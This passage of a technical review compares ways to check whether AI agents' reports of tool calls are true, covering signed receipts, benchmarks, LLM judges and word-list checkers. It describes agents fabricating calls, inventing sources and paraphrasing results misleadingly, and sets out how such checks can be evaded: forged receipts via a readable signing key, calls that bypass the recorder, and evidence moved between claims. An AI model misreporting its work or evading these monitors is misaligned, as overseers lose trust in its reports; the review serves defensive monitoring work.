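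*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that two of four vendors sign parts of a model's output. Anthropic signs the model's reasoning, and Google signs both reasoning and requests for tool calls. Such a signature shows that the vendor's model wrote the text. It can't show that the tool ran or what it returned, because the model writes the request before the call takes place. Amazon's Bedrock service keeps an audit log but doesn't sign individual calls.

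A real receipt proves little if the agent can attach it to any claim. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built 1,280 attacks that moved valid evidence between claims, runs and versions of a source. When they attached evidence to a different claim, a checker that verified the citation and the log separately caught 18% of the cases. Giving both records a shared run number raised this to 23%. Their own receipts record where the claim appears in the answer and include a single hash of the claim, the evidence and the run. Checking these receipts caught 99%. The design assumes that the recording software does not falsify records.

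### Basu's benchmark results

Basu tested the receipts on 1,800 synthetic scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 1,200 contained a planted error of one of the six types, and 600 were sound. The balanced accuracies below are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | What it uses | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts | The signed record of each call | 91% | 4% | 0.935 |
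| Trained classifier | Features of the response, such as how often it refers to tools | 68% | 10% | 0.790 |
| Similarity | How closely each claim resembles the tool output | 52% | 18% | 0.670 |
| Resampling | Differences between two answers to the same request | 45% | 12% | 0.665 |
| Pattern matching | Fixed rules, such as a search for mismatched numbers | 35% | 8% | 0.635 |

Receipts detected 94.2% of fabricated calls but only 78.4% of sources that the agent never fetched.

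None of the alternatives was an LLM judge, so the benchmark doesn't show how well a judge would have done with the same receipts or a plain log. The similarity method had the tool output and still performed poorly; two texts can be very similar and still differ in the one number that matters.

The way Basu planted the errors also favours receipts. Basu fabricated calls by citing call identifiers that didn't exist, and the checker looks up those identifiers. A real agent is more likely to write "I ran the test suite" with no identifier, unless it follows the instruction to label its claims. Basu reports that models followed this instruction 85% to 92% of the time. The checker treats every claim in an unlabelled response as unsupported, so it can't distinguish an honest agent that forgets the labels from one that invented its results.

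Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Each type of error has 200 examples, so the overall detection rate should equal the average of the six rates, which is 87%. The reported rate is 91%, which matches the average over the four languages. For pattern matching, the rates by type average 24.5%, but the reported overall rate is 35%. A single pass over 200 examples also couldn't give a rate of 94.2%, because each example is worth half a percentage point. Averaging several runs could, but the paper doesn't mention repeated runs. Basu describes the check for fabricated calls as deterministic but doesn't explain why it missed 5.8% of them. Receipts lead by a wide margin on either average, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

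The signature also has a mistake. Basu states that changing the result count would invalidate a receipt, but the signature formula leaves out both the count and the extracted facts. Anyone able to edit the stored receipts could change 3 emails to 5 without invalidating the signature. The model can't edit them in Basu's design, and a developer could fix the problem by signing the two missing fields.

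*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) allows a more direct comparison with LLM judges. Its system uses a small language model to decide whether a reply claims a completed action, and a program to search for a receipt showing that a matching call succeeded. On 250 test replies, the system was right 93.2% of the time. Two general-purpose models with 12 and 14 billion parameters, which saw the same list of executed calls, scored 6.4 and 6.8 percentage points lower. The lead is modest, and current frontier judges are much larger than these two models. In 100 of the 250 cases the agent had no tools, so any claim of a completed action was false.

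The system did worse on 60 live runs with real receipts. It caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 sound replies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.79. The small language model alone was right in 35 of the 60 cases, and adding the receipts raised this to 46.

### What a valid receipt leaves open

A receipt stays valid even when a faulty tool returns a wrong value, and neither Basu nor Maxwell claims to detect such faults. Of the claims that Basu's system marked as fully verified, 1.3% were wrong, mostly because the tool had returned bad data.

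A receipt also can't show that a conclusion follows from the evidence. An agent might read "212 passed" and report that the change is safe to release. Basu's checker would confirm that the test result exists, but whether the change is safe depends on what the tests cover. A claim with no receipt can still be true. In Basu's data, 71.2% of the claims without any tool evidence were correct.

A misleading paraphrase can pass because its details match the receipt. For example, a test program might print "212 passed, 40 skipped" and the agent might report that the whole suite passes. If the report mentions 212 at all, the number matches the receipt. The simplest rule that Hu and colleagues tested accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the cited passage. This rule would accept the claim "all 212 tests passed" based on a log line that reads "0 of 212 tests passed". Their checker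 rejected all 144 tampered receipts, but this rule accepted all 16 unsupported claims written to share words with the source. In a separate set of 20 cases, it accepted 8 of 11 unsupported claims, while a stricter rule that also looked for conflicting numbers, names and statements accepted none. On a larger set of 384 pairs, a rule of this stricter kind still accepted 7% of the unsupported claims.

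The last gap is that some calls bypass the recorder. Maxwell's recorder is a program that sits between the agent and its tools. If the agent also has a command line or web access that doesn't go through this program, a missing receipt no longer shows that nothing ran, and the checker may flag a true claim as fabricated. This is a serious limitation for coding agents, which do much of their work on the command line. A developer can route the command line through the recorder, but if the agent then runs a script that contacts ten services, the log may contain only the command that started the script.

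If the recorder stores its signing key in a file and runs under the same user account as the agent's programs, those programs may be able to read the key and sign false receipts. Maxwell recommends a separate account or container.

### Receipts in a working system

ZeroClaw Labs' *Tool Receipts* documents an agent runtime that uses Basu's idea. After each tool call, the runtime adds a signed string, called a receipt, to the result, and the model can repeat it to the user. A receipt made up by the model fails verification.

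The runtime can also list the receipts under each reply. In the documentation's example, a reply gives the weather in Istanbul as 16 °C and sunny, and the list below it has one entry for the weather tool, followed by a hash. The entry shows that the tool was called, but the user can't read the temperature from the hash. If the tool had returned 9 °C, the hash would be different but just as unreadable. ZeroClaw Labs says that receipts detect invented results, but describes no step that compares the numbers in a reply with the tool's output.

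A receipt doesn't always mean that the tool ran, because the runtime also issues receipts for calls it blocked. Maxwell's receipts avoid this ambiguity with separate fields for whether the call ran and whether it succeeded.

Other limits come from the way ZeroClaw handles its key. The runtime creates one key when it starts and uses it for every conversation until it restarts. A receipt from one conversation is therefore also valid in another, and the signature doesn't cover the conversation it came from. After a restart, nobody can verify the old receipts. Outsiders can't verify any of them, because checking an HMAC signature requires the same secret key that created it. (Maxwell uses a different kind of signature, which anyone can check with a public key.)

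Some calls also never reach the user's list. If the agent starts a second agent in the background, the runtime prints the list before the second agent has finished. A permanent database of receipts is planned but doesn't exist yet. And if the agent answers from memory when it should have used a tool, there is no call and so no receipt to check.

### Other ways to get evidence

When an autonomous agent makes calls that the user's software can't record, Basu falls back on independent checks, such as re-running any computation that should give the same result each time. But some calls, such as payments, have effects that make it a bad idea to repeat them just to check whether the agent made them.

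For web sources, Basu's checker fetches each cited page again. This check detects 78.4% of invented sources, the lowest rate of the six types. A fetch can fail because a site limits automated requests, blocks visitors from some countries or has changed the page. A successful fetch shows that the page exists, but not that the agent opened it. These independent checks add 200 to 500 milliseconds per response, compared with about 12 for receipts.

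DataRobot's *Tool Grounding* provides a test that needs neither a log nor a judge. The developer plants a unique value in the tool's data and asks the agent a question whose answer is that value. A short program then scores the reply 1 if it contains the value and 0 if it doesn't.

This test checks only the final reply, yet it can distinguish an agent that queried the tool from one that guessed. Suppose the planted value is a random six-digit number. An agent that guesses has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right, while an agent that queries the tool will nearly always report the correct number. A blind judge can't tell a guessed number from the planted one, because any six-digit number looks equally plausible, but the program can compare the reply with the number the developer planted.

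DataRobot calls a match "un-fakeable proof", which is true only if the agent can't get the value another way. A coding agent with access to the project's files might find the value in the test data without using the tool. A score of 0 is ambiguous, since the agent may have guessed, refused or skipped the tool. The method suits evaluations better than daily use, because a developer can't plant values in every database that a real user asks about. But for test reports, a developer could have the test program print a new random string after each run and require the agent to include it. An agent that never ran the tests would have no string to report, although one that edited the source code after its last run would still have a valid string.

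A judge can also inspect the environment. *AJ-Bench* contains 516 agent runs on 155 tasks, which involve web searches, files, databases and office documents. Every judge read the material from the agent's run, and some could also search the web or examine a copy of the environment's final state. With these tools, GPT-5-mini's F1 score rose from 0.590 to 0.724, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 0.645 to 0.773.

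The benefit of giving the judge tools varied widely by task. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint files but less than 2 on a database, perhaps because the record of database commands already showed most of what had changed. More reasoning didn't reliably help, as GPT-5-mini scored 0.760 at medium effort but 0.738 at high effort. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.751 without tools, better than GPT-5-mini with tools at its lowest effort setting.

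These scores are less impressive than they look. If half the runs were successful, a judge that called every run a success would have an F1 score of 0.667. Most of the judges without tools scored below that baseline, and the best judge with tools was only about 11 points above it. Inspecting the environment can't replace a log, because the final state of the code doesn't show whether the agent ran the tests.

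### Judges that have the evidence and still get it wrong

LLM judges sometimes rely on their own beliefs instead of the evidence. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told 13 judges to grade answers against a supplied reference answer. They then replaced the references with wrong ones and scored the judges on whether their grades followed the new reference. Half the answers matched the wrong reference.

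With random replacements for the reference answers to a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the same as a judge that rejects everything. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. The judges often rejected answers that agreed with the reference they were given. Accuracy hardly changed when the replacement matched a judge's own answer, which suggests that the judges could do the task and erred because the reference conflicted with their own answers.

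When the question is what a tool returned, the log is the correct reference, even if the tool was wrong. If a search returned Sydney as the capital of Australia and the agent accurately reported that result, a judge that relied on its own knowledge instead of the log would wrongly flag the report.

Newer models may be much less prone to judging by their own beliefs instead of the reference they are given. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same science questions. Qwen-3-30B scored 49.3% with the replaced references, while the version trained to reason before answering scored 85.2%. When Lee and colleagues instead prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, its drop grew from 49 to 66 points. The problem was also smaller for facts that change quickly, presumably because judges hold weaker beliefs about them. A judge is unlikely to have a belief about how many tests passed this afternoon,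 so this kind of error should be rarer with test logs than with general knowledge.

A judge can also accept the evidence and overlook what a rewrite has lost. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) studied systems that store short memories of conversations for an agent to use later. In one example, a user says that someone said Alice was promoted this morning, and the system stores that Alice was made an administrator on a specific date. An agent that reads this memory might give her access she shouldn't have.

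Kwon compared LLM judges with a program that uses word lists to find missing signs of doubt, such as "might" or "someone said". Both had the source and the stored memory. The judges also had to decide whether the memory would mislead a later reader.

| Checker | Bad memories flagged (of 20) | Share of flags that were correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | 19 | 73% | 0.83 |
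| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 91% | 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 100% | 0.65 |

The balanced accuracies follow from Kwon's figures and the 24 sound memories in the same set. The judges rarely raised false alarms, but they missed at least half of the bad memories. Their explanations often noted that the memory kept the "core fact". This was true, but it didn't address whether the source had been sure of that fact.

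On a second set, with unusual phrasings that Kwon wrote to avoid the word lists, the results reversed, with Haiku catching 92% of the bad memories and the program 58%. Both sets are small, the labels on the real memories depend on one person's judgement, and Kwon tried only one set of instructions for the judges. A prompt that asked specifically about lost doubt might have done better.

General-purpose models are also poor at comparing an answer with a tool's output. Ivanov and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6 the full record of each tool call. The models' F1 scores were about 0.55 on answers that contradicted the tool and averaged about 0.65 across sound answers and three kinds of fault. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the average for all three models. After training on similar examples, a model with only 2 billion parameters scored 0.93 on contradictions and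 0.95 on average.

The trained model had an advantage because its training and test examples came from the same process, which can leave accidental clues in both. Before Ivanov and colleagues corrected the dataset, for example, 99% of the examples in one category ended with a sentence that began "Would you like". The general models may also have lost points because their instructions put invented names and amounts in a different category than the dataset does. Even so, three capable models that could see the whole record made many mistakes on a task that looks like simple comparison.

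### Which checks need a language model

Kwon proposes a useful rule, which is to use a program when a developer can list all the ways something might be written, and a model otherwise. English has a limited set of common words for "not", and a word list for negation reached an F1 score of 0.91 on texts it wasn't built for. The ways to express doubt can't be fully listed. After Kwon added forty terms to catch one set of unusual phrasings, the word list caught 92% of them, up from 25%, but it caught only 14% of a new set of similarly unusual phrasings. On ordinary sentences, a language model found 79% of the expressions of doubt and the word list found 62%, with about the same precision.

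An agent's log has a fixed format, so a program can find the test command and the number it returned. The agent's report is free text, in which "All 212 tests passed", "the suite is green" and "nothing broke" can all describe the same result. A language model is better than a program at recognising when they do.

| Question | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence claim that a call took place? | Language model | Agents can phrase the claim in countless ways |
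| Did the call run, and did it succeed? | Program | The log has a field for each |
| Did the tests run after the last edit? | Program | The log contains the order of events |
| Does the reported number match the tool's? | Program, once a model has identified the claim | Two numbers either match or don't |
| Does the cited page exist? | Program | It can fetch the page, though a failed fetch proves little |
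| Does the report leave out a doubt or a failure? | Program for common phrases, language model for the rest | Word lists miss unfamiliar phrasings |
| Does the evidence justify the conclusion? | Language model, with a person for important decisions | No fixed rule covers every inference |

Many reports need both a model and a program to check them. In Maxwell's system, a model finds the claims and a program looks for the receipts, but the system raised 13 false alarms on 34 sound live replies, so matching claims to receipts is still difficult. Kwon limits the model further. The model reads one sentence at a time, decides whether it expresses doubt or names a source, and must quote the words that led to its answer. A program then discards the answer if the quoted words aren't in the sentence.

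The order of the checks also matters. Kwon tried letting the model flag memories that the program had already passed. This raised the share of bad memories caught to 93% on the unusual phrasings. On the real ones, the model flagged three more memories, all of them sound.
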